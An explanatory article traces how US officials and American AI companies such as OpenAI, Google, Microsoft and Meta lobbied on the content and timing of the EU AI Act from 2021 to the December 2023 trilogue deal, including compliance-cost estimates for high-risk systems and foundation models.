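# How the US government and US AI companies reacted to the timeline of the EU AI Act

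## 2021 to early 2023: the law's timetable and the first American requests

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. Negotiators reached political agreement in December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. It also binds companies outside Europe. A Californian firm has to comply if it sells an AI system in the EU or if people there use its system's output. American companies build most of the large general-purpose models, so the US government and US industry took an early interest in the bill.

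The Act's "timeline" can mean either the date by which lawmakers wanted to agree the text or the dates the text set for companies to start complying. Someone could object to one and not the other. Most of what Americans asked for in 2022 concerned the law's content, not its timing.

### What the Act does and how the EU passed it

The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers by risk, as *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or personal traits. High-risk uses, such as hiring, carry most of the duties, including risk management, data checks, human oversight and accuracy. For limited-risk uses, companies mainly have to be transparent, for instance by telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk uses carry no specific duties.

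The scheme comes from product safety law. The provider, which is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. For some products, an outside organisation called a notified body must certify this. The deployer (the "user" in the 2022 drafts), which is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, has lighter duties.

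An EU law of this kind needs the approval of both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each adopts its own position on the Commission's proposal. Their representatives then meet the Commission in closed negotiations, called the trilogue, and if they reach a political agreement, lawyers finish the text and both institutions vote on it. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023. The trilogue ended in December 2023 after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour marathon. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed on 21 May. Under the Act as adopted, the bans were to apply from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose AI from August 2025 and most of the rest from August 2026, although the EU later postponed the high-risk duties.

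### The election deadline

Europeans were to elect a new Parliament on 6-9 June 2024. Under the Parliament's rules, any business on which the full chamber has not taken a final decision lapses at the last sitting before an election (Grošek, 2024, *Unfinished business from the ninth term*). The Conference of Presidents, made up of the Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups, can revive lapsed business in the new term.

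So an unfinished AI Act would probably have survived. After the 2019 election, the Conference resumed work on 37 ordinary bills on which the old Parliament had not adopted a first position, and it listed another 83 that had got further. The Parliament asked the Commission to withdraw only 12 proposals. Eunews reported in June 2024 that the Conference in principle resumes all files except those that are obsolete or will be replaced by a new proposal, and that an announcement was likely that October.

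An Associated Press report, Euronews' *The EU's AI Act* (2023), put the deadline for the European Parliament's final vote at April 2024, before members left to campaign. After that, the bill would have to wait until later in the year and would pass to new leaders, who might think differently about AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons gave the dates of the last sitting before the election as 22 to 25 April. In May 2023, Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian liberal who led the Parliament's work on the bill with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, was already stressing the need to finish before the end of the term, according to Agence Europe's *Despite “major battles” ahead* (2023). A late agreement would also have delayed companies' duties under the law, since companies normally get a transition period of about two years after adoption.

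### ChatGPT and a bill built around uses

In the Commission's 2021 draft, a system's risk depended on its "intended purpose", as stated in the provider's instructions and sales material. A large language model has no single purpose, unlike a program for screening job applications, because the same model can write a poem, code or a rejection letter. In May 2022 France, which held the Council's rotating presidency for the first half of that year, tried to fill this gap with an amendment on general-purpose AI. Under the amendment, providers of general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk products would themselves have had to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems. Few people outside specialist circles discussed it at the time (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

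OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Council adopted its position on the Act six days later. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) says that some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, but only once the Commission had specified how in a later legal act, after consultation and an impact assessment. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023) reported that Tudorache called this kicking the can down the road. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for industry, saw no need for a special answer to ChatGPT. He told a parliamentary hearing in March 2023 that it was one application and another would follow, and he hoped that the Parliament would speed up.

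Parliament's work on the Act slowed down in early 2023. By January ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) argued that a tool with so many users and contexts strained the Act's whole risk-based approach. In February Tudorache and Benifei proposed to list systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. *ChatGPT amendment shows the EU is regulating by outrage* (Center for Data Innovation, 2023) objected that this would include the spelling and style checker Grammarly and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. *Artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, had expected committee votes by the end of March and a vote of the full Parliament in mid-April. Agence Europe reported that members postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April because of ChatGPT and similar systems. The full Parliament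 voted in June, about two months later than Bird & Bird had expected and a year before the next European election.

### The US non-paper of October 2022

The US government had put its main requests in writing before ChatGPT came out. In October 2022 it sent a non-paper, an unofficial and non-binding document, to the Commission and to selected officials in some EU capitals. It was responding to revisions of the draft law by the Czech government, which had taken over the Council presidency from France. Euractiv obtained the document and reported in *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* that it followed much of the feedback the US had given EU lawmakers in March 2022.

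In the *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*, US officials were polite about the bill's structure but asked for substantial changes. They wanted a definition of AI that excluded simple software, such as systems that follow handwritten rules, and offered a US federal definition as a model. They wanted regulators to assess each system individually instead of classifying it by category, considering possible sources of threats, the system's weaknesses, and the likelihood and scale of harm. They also wanted companies to be able to appeal if they thought a regulator had wrongly classed their product as high-risk.

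On general-purpose AI, they urged the EU to separate the duties of the original manufacturer from those of companies that build high-risk products on its system. They argued that a manufacturer may not know who later uses its system, or in what setting, and so cannot carry out the repeated risk reviews that the Act requires. Applying those duties to every provider, they wrote, would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". They also opposed requiring providers to share trade secrets with the companies building on their systems.

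The US also wanted "like-minded international partners" to take part at least in a subgroup of the AI Board, the body of national authorities that the Act would create. It wanted European standards bodies to be free to adopt American standards in whole or in part, and it disliked a phrase that made "digital sovereignty" a goal of standard-setting. It warned that many US agencies would stop sharing information with European counterparts if the Act exposed their methods to EU regulators.

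The US officials raised timing at the very end. They wrote that international standards and test methods for AI were still in development, as were the criteria for accrediting "notified bodies", which would certify products. If the Act took effect before these bodies were ready, products that needed a certificate would reach the EU market late. The officials were objecting to the dates of application, but they proposed no date and did not ask the Europeans to negotiate more slowly. Most high-risk systems would have avoided the certification delay, because the Commission's proposal let their providers assess themselves. The Council's text partly addressed the problem by applying its rules on notified bodies three months after the law entered into force, earlier than most of its other rules. This would let governments appoint certifiers early, but it would not provide the missing standards.

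The Americans got only some of what they wanted in the Council's position. The Council narrowed the definition of AI but kept "logic- and knowledge-based" systems in it. It did not classify systems as high-risk if their output was "purely accessory" to a decision, a test that was already in the Czech drafts and that the US had welcomed in its non-paper. It kept the list of high-risk uses rather than replacing it with individual assessments. The exemption for foreign authorities still covered only law enforcement and judicial cooperation under international agreements, although the US had asked the Council to lift those limits.

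### OpenAI's white paper

OpenAI was also lobbying on the same draft, but less publicly. The public learned of this in June 2023 from *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which published documents that TIME had obtained under freedom of information rules. By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring capitals to call for AI regulation, and had briefly suggested that the company might leave the EU.

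Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not say what good regulation would look like. The company seems to have given its answer in the seven-page white paper it sent to the Commission and the Council in September.

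OpenAI made four requests in it. One was to change an exemption in the French draft for providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. A provider would lose the exemption if it had reason to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI pointed out that this gave providers a reason not to look for misuse, and proposed to exempt those that excluded high-risk uses, checked regularly for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. It also wanted to drop a clause from the Parliament's draft of April 2022 that would have made a system high-risk if it wrote text that a reader could mistake for a human's. It said that labelling rules elsewhere in the bill were enough. It asked that safety updates should not require a new conformity assessment. It also wanted the high-risk categories for education and employment to cover the use of AI in decisions about people, but not in drafting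 exam questions or job advertisements.

Three of the four requests match changes in the text that the Parliament adopted in June 2023. The adopted version no longer included the wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk, or the clause on human-seeming text. It also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Perrigo did not identify a matching change for the fourth request, on safety updates.

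Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for." Leufer read the paper as a plea to trust the company to regulate itself. In his view, OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, that the bill had changed a lot since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

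The documents show what OpenAI wanted, but not that it caused the changes, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. Many others wanted the same things. In the same month BSA (2022), a software industry group, led ten associations in asking the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act, and Microsoft and Google had lobbied along similar lines. The timing is another reason for doubt. By 16 September 2022 Euractiv had seen a Czech draft under which a system would be high-risk only if it had a major impact on a decision, much like the exemption that Leufer credited to OpenAI's wishes. The Parliament was still considering listing text generators as high-risk in February 2023, five months after the white paper. Centre-right members opposed the idea then for reasons of their own, according to The European Conservative.

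None of this clears the industry as a whole. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* describes years of pressure from US technology companies, followed by a "last-ditch push by the US Government", and many requests for the same change can alter a text even when no single letter does. A submission by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) shows that the US Commerce Department was collecting complaints from business about foreign AI rules in October 2022. That may explain why government and industry sounded alike, but it is not evidence that either dictated the other's text.

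### Who should carry the duties

The non-paper and the white paper both argue that a general-purpose model is only as risky as the use someone makes of it, so the law should place its duties on whoever chooses a risky use. AmCham EU, which lobbies for American companies in Europe, made this argument most bluntly in its *AI Act updated position* (2022). It said that general-purpose tools are not AI systems until a customer gives them a purpose, and that duties for their makers would add cost without addressing any actual risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told senior US and EU officials the following March that Europeans might lose access to useful low-risk systems.

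However, while a bank that rents access to a language model can control how its staff use it, the bank usually cannot inspect the training data, and it cannot retrain the model if the answers turn out to be biased. Iverna McGowan of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that without rules for the developer there would be no accountability further down the chain. According to Gstrein and colleagues, the Parliament similarly reasoned that if the developer tests for bias and documents the model early, every product built on it benefits.

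The American documents partly support this side. US officials said that suppliers know little about how their systems are later used, yet OpenAI told the same Europeans that it reviewed customers' sign-ups, set extra checks for sensitive fields and cut off repeat abusers, which it could do because customers reached GPT-3 through its servers. A developer that lets others download its model can't monitor them in this way. If the duties pass to the deployer, it also needs information from the developer, some of which the US wanted to protect as trade secrets.

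The American argument is strongest against the French draft, which took little account of how much control a provider had. It is weaker against dividing duties between providers and the companies that use their systems, which was the approach the Parliament was moving towards. By March 2023, MLex reported, the Parliament's negotiators were discussing certification for companies that put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, and duties for the system's provider to give those companies information, document the system's behaviour and assess the risk of misuse. The text of June 2023 had separate duties for "foundation models", large models on which others build applications. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category.

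## May to October 2023: Altman's remark and the State Department's warning

By May 2023 members of the European Parliament had agreed a draft with duties for providers of foundation models and were preparing to vote on it in June. OpenAI had criticised earlier drafts in an unpublished 2022 white paper. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly criticised the law while touring Europe in May, and news outlets reported that he was threatening to pull OpenAI out of Europe.

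### Altman's remark and his tweet

Altman spoke at University College London on 24 May. On the sidelines, he told TIME that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but had "a lot" of criticisms of the wording (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, adding that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He also called the law "not inherently flawed" and said on stage that he would like something between the traditional European and American approaches. Eight days earlier, he had asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could take a licence away.

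Altman objected mainly to the category of high-risk systems. Perrigo explained that under the wording at the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, might count as high-risk and so face extra safety requirements. It isn't clear which text Altman had in mind. The Council's version would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI at a later date, whereas the Parliament's new draft had separate duties for foundation models. SiliconANGLE's *Never mind* (2023) linked his remark to those newer duties.

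Altman also told Reuters that day that the current draft was "over-regulating", but that OpenAI had heard lawmakers were going to pull it back. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023), he suggested one possible change, to the definition of a general-purpose AI system.

Breton, the industry commissioner, responded on Thursday. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023) reports that he told Reuters the rules protected citizens' security and well-being "and this cannot be bargained". On Twitter he wrote that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" by claiming that Europe's rules were holding up the rollout of generative AI. Altman's published remarks had been about whether OpenAI could meet the requirements, not about delays to its products.

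Members of the Parliament were just as annoyed. *ChatGPT maker's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, gives their replies. Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two leads on the bill, said, "I don't see any dilution happening anytime soon," and invited Altman to explain his concerns. Two sources told Reuters that Altman had cancelled a visit to Brussels that week. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member who had worked on the draft, said that she and her colleagues should not let themselves "be blackmailed by American companies". She said that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data, transparency and safety, its systems were not fit for the European market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, expected some amendments but no change of direction.

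On 26 May, Altman tweeted about a "very productive week of conversations in Europe" and said OpenAI was excited to continue operating there and "of course" had no plans to leave.

Most reports treated this as a retreat. DW (2023) called it a U-turn, and ITPro wrote that the backlash appeared to have made Altman renege. The timing fits that reading, since the tweet came a day after Breton's rebuke.

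Altman's words fit a conditional warning better than a threat to leave. He had said that OpenAI would try to comply and would stop operating only if it couldn't. Reuters' first report, which Rappler carried, kept that condition. By Friday Reuters was writing that he had threatened to leave if the EU "overregulated". That is a much stronger claim, because a company can think a law excessive and still be able to obey it. The tweet did not withdraw the original condition, since a company with no plans to leave may still have to stop operating if it cannot comply. The Decoder wrote that Altman was "just stating the obvious" and that OpenAI had never meant to hand Google a market of more than 500 million customers.

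Still, the lawmakers had some reason to feel pressed. They were writing the requirements that OpenAI might be unable to meet, and Altman had told a reporter that he expected them to soften the draft. Nils Rauer of the law firm Pinsent Masons told Reuters it was "no surprise" that Altman had spoken up while they were working on it, although he thought OpenAI was unlikely to abandon such a large market. The remark was probably a conditional warning that also served as lobbying, and the headlines turned it into an ultimatum. Either way, Altman was objecting to the law's content, not asking for slower negotiations or more time to comply.

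### Google's pact and the code of conduct

Also on 24 May, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, agreed with Breton to work on an "AI Pact" because the law would take effect too late. Breton said companies would join on a "voluntary basis ahead of the legal deadline". Quartz contrasted Alphabet's proactive approach with the wait-and-see approach of other companies.

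Google and OpenAI differed in tone, but the pact committed Google to very little. It was voluntary and unenforceable, and Google could still lobby over the binding text. Pichai's worry about timing did not contradict Altman's complaint, because Pichai was talking about the years before the duties applied, while Altman was talking about whether OpenAI could carry them out.

A week later, on 31 May, US and EU ministers discussed the same gap in Luleå, Sweden, at a meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, where the two sides coordinate economic and technology policy. The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023), a Reuters report, says that Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, thought the Act would take effect in two and a half to three years "in the best of cases". She considered that far too late and wanted the two sides to promote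 a voluntary code of conduct in the meantime, perhaps with watermarks on AI output and external audits. She promised a draft within weeks.

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken supported the code. NY1 quoted him saying that "we feel the fierce urgency of now", particularly about generative AI, and that voluntary codes should be open to all like-minded countries. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was more guarded. According to Nextgov's *Emerging tech, misinformation dominate May transatlantic council talks* (2023), she wanted to reduce the risks "in the here and now" without stifling innovation, which she called a real challenge.

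Blinken was much less favorable toward the bill itself. Bloomberg later reported that he had objected to a number of the Parliament's proposals on generative AI when he met Commission officials in Sweden, though the report did not list them. Agence Europe's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council, Thierry Breton stresses importance of global rules* (2023) noted that Breton also met Blinken that day and pressed for "global rules", two weeks before the Parliament was due to vote.

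The two sides kept this disagreement out of their joint statement (The White House, 2023). They reaffirmed a "risk-based approach", a phrase that suited both because the Europeans used it for their binding law and the Americans for voluntary guidance. They also added generative AI to a joint programme on measuring and managing AI risks, and announced that their experts had listed 65 key terms. The section on AI mentions neither the AI Act nor the code of conduct.

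Vestager saw the code as an interim measure until the law took effect. The Biden administration had more reason to see voluntary rules as a policy in themselves, since it relied heavily on them without legislation from Congress, as Mintz's *Foreshadowing Biden’s AI Executive Order?* (2023) explained. The Commission took its work on the code to the G7, whose leaders agreed on the resulting code that October. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* described it as consistent with the binding rules the EU was still negotiating.

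US officials disagreed about those binding rules. Some at the White House and the Commerce Department supported the EU's strong measures for products such as ChatGPT, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in OODA Loop's *ChatGPT’s Riskiness Splits Biden Administration on EU’s AI Rules*. National security officials and some people at the State Department feared that aggressive regulation would put the United States at a competitive disadvantage. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said US officials had arrived in Sweden without a coherent response to the EU's plan.

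### The State Department's analysis

The trilogue began once the Parliament adopted its text in June. In early autumn, the State Department sent its European counterparts a written analysis. Bloomberg obtained the documents and reported on them on 6 October, in an article that the Borneo Bulletin reprinted as *EU’s AI policy will only benefit ‘Big Tech’, US warns*.

The analysis dealt mostly with the Parliament's version, including its rules on generative AI. The State Department complained that some of these rules rested on terms that were "vague or undefined". It also disliked the Parliament's attention to how companies develop AI models, and preferred rules about the risks of how people use them. US officials had made much the same argument in their 2022 non-paper, before the Parliament wrote any duties for foundation models.

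The department warned that the law risked "dampening the expected boost to productivity" in Europe and might cause "a migration of jobs and investment to other markets". It said the rules would probably also reduce investment in AI research and commercialisation in the EU, making European firms less competitive, because training large language models takes a lot of resources. According to Bloomberg, the department also warned that the law would favour companies that could afford to comply and would hurt smaller ones. The department included a line-by-line edit of certain provisions with its analysis.

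If the US government had cared only about its largest technology companies, it would have had little reason to object to a law that favoured them. The State Department may have believed that the rules were bad for everyone. Harm to small European firms was also the argument most likely to persuade European governments. One of Bloomberg's sources said that member states had echoed some of the American concerns, and that the Americans had offered their comments in a spirit of cooperation. TNW's *EU’s AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (2023) cited a June letter in which executives of some of Europe's biggest companies also criticised the draft, saying it "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty".

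Public knowledge of the analysis comes from documents that Bloomberg saw and from anonymous sources. The State Department and the Commission declined to comment. TNW and Mintz repeated Bloomberg's quotations, so they do not independently corroborate its report. Bloomberg did not say which terms the department found vague or which lines it wanted to change, so it is hard to trace any influence on the final text.

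The analysis did not necessarily represent the whole administration's view. It came from the State Department, where some officials had already been sceptical in May. Borneo Bulletin reported that Washington had sent the Europeans mixed messages, and that some American officials had come to view mandatory rules more favourably as AI developers and ethicists warned of harm. Mintz described the usual view among analysts as "qualified disagreement" with the EU's approach, and saw the documents as a sign of discomfort "in some quarters" of the administration.

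Bloomberg's description of the analysis mentioned no request for a delay. European officials hoped for a deal by the end of the year, and the Americans were trying to change its contents.

### Do compliance costs favour large firms?

A fixed cost is a greater burden for a small firm than for a large one, and the Commission's own research can be used to estimate the difference. The Commission ordered a study of companies' compliance costs for the 2021 impact assessment that accompanied the bill. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) put the combined cost of five requirements for high-risk systems at about €29,300 a year for each system. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

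A firm with €1 million in annual revenue that sells one such system would spend 2.9% of its revenue on the five requirements. A firm with €10 billion in revenue would spend 0.0003% on one high-risk system, or 0.03% on a hundred. If the smaller firm normally keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the €29,300 would take 29% of that profit.

Some small firms would pay much more, because the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for keeping its products up to standard. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, estimated that a new quality management system costs between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. For the firm that earns €1 million, the maintenance alone would be 7% of revenue.

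Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that a somewhat larger firm, with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% profit margin, would lose 40% of its profits. This implies a cost of €400,000, the figure that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the bill, had published for a small business with one high-risk product. CEPS had already objected to that figure because it suspected that the Center had added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. On those numbers, Voss's firm could lose 40% of its profits in the first year, but the quality management system would cost it only about 7% of profits in each later year.

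Many other firms would pay less than the headline figures, or nothing. The study estimated that only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. Its cost estimate also assumed that a company met none of the requirements already, although most companies would presumably check a product's accuracy before selling it. The Center for Data Innovation put the cost to European businesses at €31 billion over five years. According to CEPS, the Center seemed to have applied the full compliance cost to all spending on AI. Applying it to only a tenth of that spending would give a total of about €3 billion.

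So the American argument is a good one for a small company that builds its own high-risk system, especially if it has to set up quality management from scratch. However, the duties for high-risk systems had been in the bill since 2021. The State Department was now criticising the duties that the Parliament had added in 2023 for developers of foundation models, and few small firms could afford to train a large model.

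The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of those duties, which were in Article 28b of the Parliament's text and included testing, evaluation by independent experts, technical documentation and quality management. The Future Society, a non-profit, wanted strict rules for these models but tried not to understate the costs. For example, it assumed San Francisco salaries and five extra staff for at least three months for each model. It grouped models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

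| Model size (training operations) | Investment in the model | Cost of complying | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society counted six private developers with models above the lowest of these sizes: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. All except Baidu were American. The State Department had predicted that the rules would deter investment because training is so expensive, but on these estimates compliance matters least for the most expensive models.

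The duties could also help smaller companies. Article 28b required the developer to supply documentation and clear instructions so that firms building on its model could meet their own obligations. A start-up using GPT-4 to screen job applicants would still have to comply with the high-risk rules, but it would not have to investigate the model from scratch. The developer might raise prices to recover some of its costs, but a million euros spread over all of GPT-4's customers would add little to each bill.

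The same table shows a weakness in this reply. Compliance costs hardly change with the size of the model, so the smallest developer in the table pays six times as large a share as OpenAI. For even smaller developers, the burden could become serious. A company that spent €5 million on a model and faced the same €0.8 million in compliance costs would have to add about 16% to its budget. The Parliament's article set no minimum size and covered models released under free and open-source licences. Companies that adapted someone else's model into a generative AI system also had some duties, such as publishing a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

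A size threshold would remove much of this problem, and The Future Society assumed one in its analysis. Fortune (2024) judged that the final Act required the biggest technology companies, most of them American, to comply in full, while Europe's start-ups would probably have years to grow before they faced the same rules.

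## November and December 2023: lobbying as the deal closed

In a plan that became public on 17 October 2023, the trilogue negotiators considered applying the strictest duties to a top tier of "very capable" foundation models. Their developers would need a strategy for reducing risks and would have to undergo regular outside audits. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* cites an estimate by The Future Society that about ten companies would fall into this tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for any foundation model, and for a few weeks the whole law looked as if it might fail.

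### The deadlock over foundation models

Parliament's representatives ended a negotiating session early on 10 November, after France and Germany sought to withdraw the planned rules. The two countries argued that the rules would hurt young European companies such as the Paris start-up Mistral. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, would have given the law at most a 10% chance of passing that day, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. By the following Wednesday he put it at 50%. Tudorache called the next session, on 6 December, "the last date", because the June elections left little time after it.

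About a week after the walkout, France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, describes it as "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to write a model card explaining how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. A governance body could check the cards. Companies would face no penalties at first, although governments could introduce them later if companies broke the code.

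This would have helped American companies a good deal. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, explained that the law could still cover the ChatGPT app, but not GPT-4, the model behind it. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), the researcher Jascha Bareis argued that the costs of compliance and liability would move from the largest AI companies to the thousands of public agencies and smaller firms that use their models. By then, the United States had also introduced duties for the models themselves. Bareis pointed out that President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers of foundation models to notify the US government of their safety tests.

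Some European politicians disagreed with the three governments. Voss, who had warned in 2022 about the Act's cost to small firms, rejected their proposal because he thought even minimum standards had to cover transparency and cybersecurity. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Altman, which gave supporters of binding rules a new argument. "We cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders," Benifei said in Reuters' *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, also thought the episode showed the need for regulation.

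In the second half of November, the Commission offered a compromise that dropped the term "foundation models" but would have required developers of particularly powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer thought the talks would quite possibly slip into 2024 because the compromise was so much weaker than what the Parliament wanted.

### What the companies asked for

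The US companies had already sent their requests to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained some of the companies' papers from the Swedish government under freedom of information rules.

In early September Google wrote that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft preferred the Parliament's approach to the Council's, but wanted to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. The US government had proposed in August that these experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

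Google and Microsoft took different positions on the plan for a top tier. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the plan became public, Microsoft argued that the law should cover only the most capable models. Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier. It compared the plan to regulating how a manufacturer builds a car instead of crash-testing the car.

Meta sent governments a 134-page document laid out in four columns, like the one the negotiators were using. Three columns reprinted the Commission, Parliament and Council texts, and the fourth contained "Meta's suggestion", with new wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles.

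In the last two weeks before the deal, most of the public requests came from trade associations. DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a statement of 23 November, supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. The Hindu's *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models* (2023), another Reuters report, mentioned that Apple and Google were members of DigitalEurope. Neither company signed the statement, whose 33 signatories were all associations. DigitalEurope (2026) has since objected to being called a Big Tech body, saying that large technology companies are a small part of its membership.

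The 33 associations also warned that a company with 50 employees could face costs of "well over €300,000" for a single AI product. They took the figure from the Commission's 2021 study, which dealt with high-risk systems. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of most AI products, and it does not cover the foundation model rules that the associations were trying to limit.

On 27 November six more associations, including the American groups BSA, CCIA and ITI, published BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). They argued that rules for general-purpose models would regulate a type of technology instead of the risk of its use, and that labels such as "highly capable" and "high impact" had no clear link to risk. They wanted a formal way for developers to pass information to the companies using their models, and no new copyright duties in the Act.

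The six associations did not ask the negotiators to take longer. They came closest when they complained that the copyright duties were "late additions" without an impact assessment, and when they said that any test of a model's capability should follow a thorough review of the science and consultation with experts. Such a review would have taken time, but they asked for it only as a condition of that one rule.

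The next day Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told the European Business Summit that "the race should be for the best AI regulations, not the first AI regulations" (Walker, 2023, *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*). Some negotiators did feel they were in a race. Benifei had told the IAPP's conference that month that they felt "the urge to come to an agreement" as the United States, Britain and the G7 made moves of their own.

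Walker's line was the closest a large US company came in these weeks to publicly objecting to the Act's pace. However, he did not propose a delay, and he listed the Act among the government initiatives that encouraged him. His requests were about the content of the rules, which he wanted to be proportionate, risk-based and built on existing law.

European companies complained about haste more directly. The European Round Table for Industry, a forum of 60 business leaders, warned in its *ERT Letter on Regulation of Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2023) that lawmakers might damage Europe's competitiveness "in a rush to conclude the trilogue negotiations". A spokesperson for Siemens Healthineers, the German medical technology company, told Reuters that people no longer cared about the content and "just want to get it done".

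The business leaders agreed with the Americans that the Act should regulate how AI is used, but they also wanted it to require model developers to tell customers about training data, model parameters and test results. European manufacturers mostly buy AI models from abroad, so they had an interest in disclosure that the sellers did not share.

### How much access companies had

In 2023, 66% of the meetings on AI held by members of the European Parliament were with corporate interests, and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials were with industry, according to Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. The figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory, where Vranken works.

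The first figure represents 185 of 277 meetings, and the second 84 of 97. For the Parliament, the group used records of members' registered meetings collected by Parltrack, a site that tracks the Parliament's work. The group counted meetings whose descriptions mentioned AI in any language, then sorted the lobbyists into categories such as industry, civil society and academia.

Both percentages include trade associations and European companies, so they do not measure American access alone. The Parliament's data stop on 12 October, before the deadlock. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before the Parliament's vote in June, so the data mostly cover lobbying over the Parliament's own position. They also exclude meetings that members did not register.

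Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce still had the most meetings with members of the European Parliament. Google also reported ten meetings with commissioners and their staff, compared with twelve for all civil society groups combined.

None of this proves that the meetings changed anyone's mind. The Parliament still adopted duties for foundation models after months of intense lobbying, although by then it had dropped the idea of treating general-purpose AI as high-risk by default.

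### American or European pressure?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributed the three governments' turnaround to "Big Tech's intense lobbying". Others think European companies had more influence, mainly Mistral and the German language model developer Aleph Alpha.

Little academic work addresses this question. Wang (2025) argues in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, that the European companies had the decisive influence. He used process tracing, which means reconstructing a sequence of events and checking which explanation fits each step. In his account, EU lawmakers resisted the American multinationals until June 2023 and gave way only after Mistral and Aleph Alpha joined the lobbying. He says the two start-ups succeeded because they had better access to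 their own governments, their information seemed more credible, and they shared the EU's wish for technological independence.

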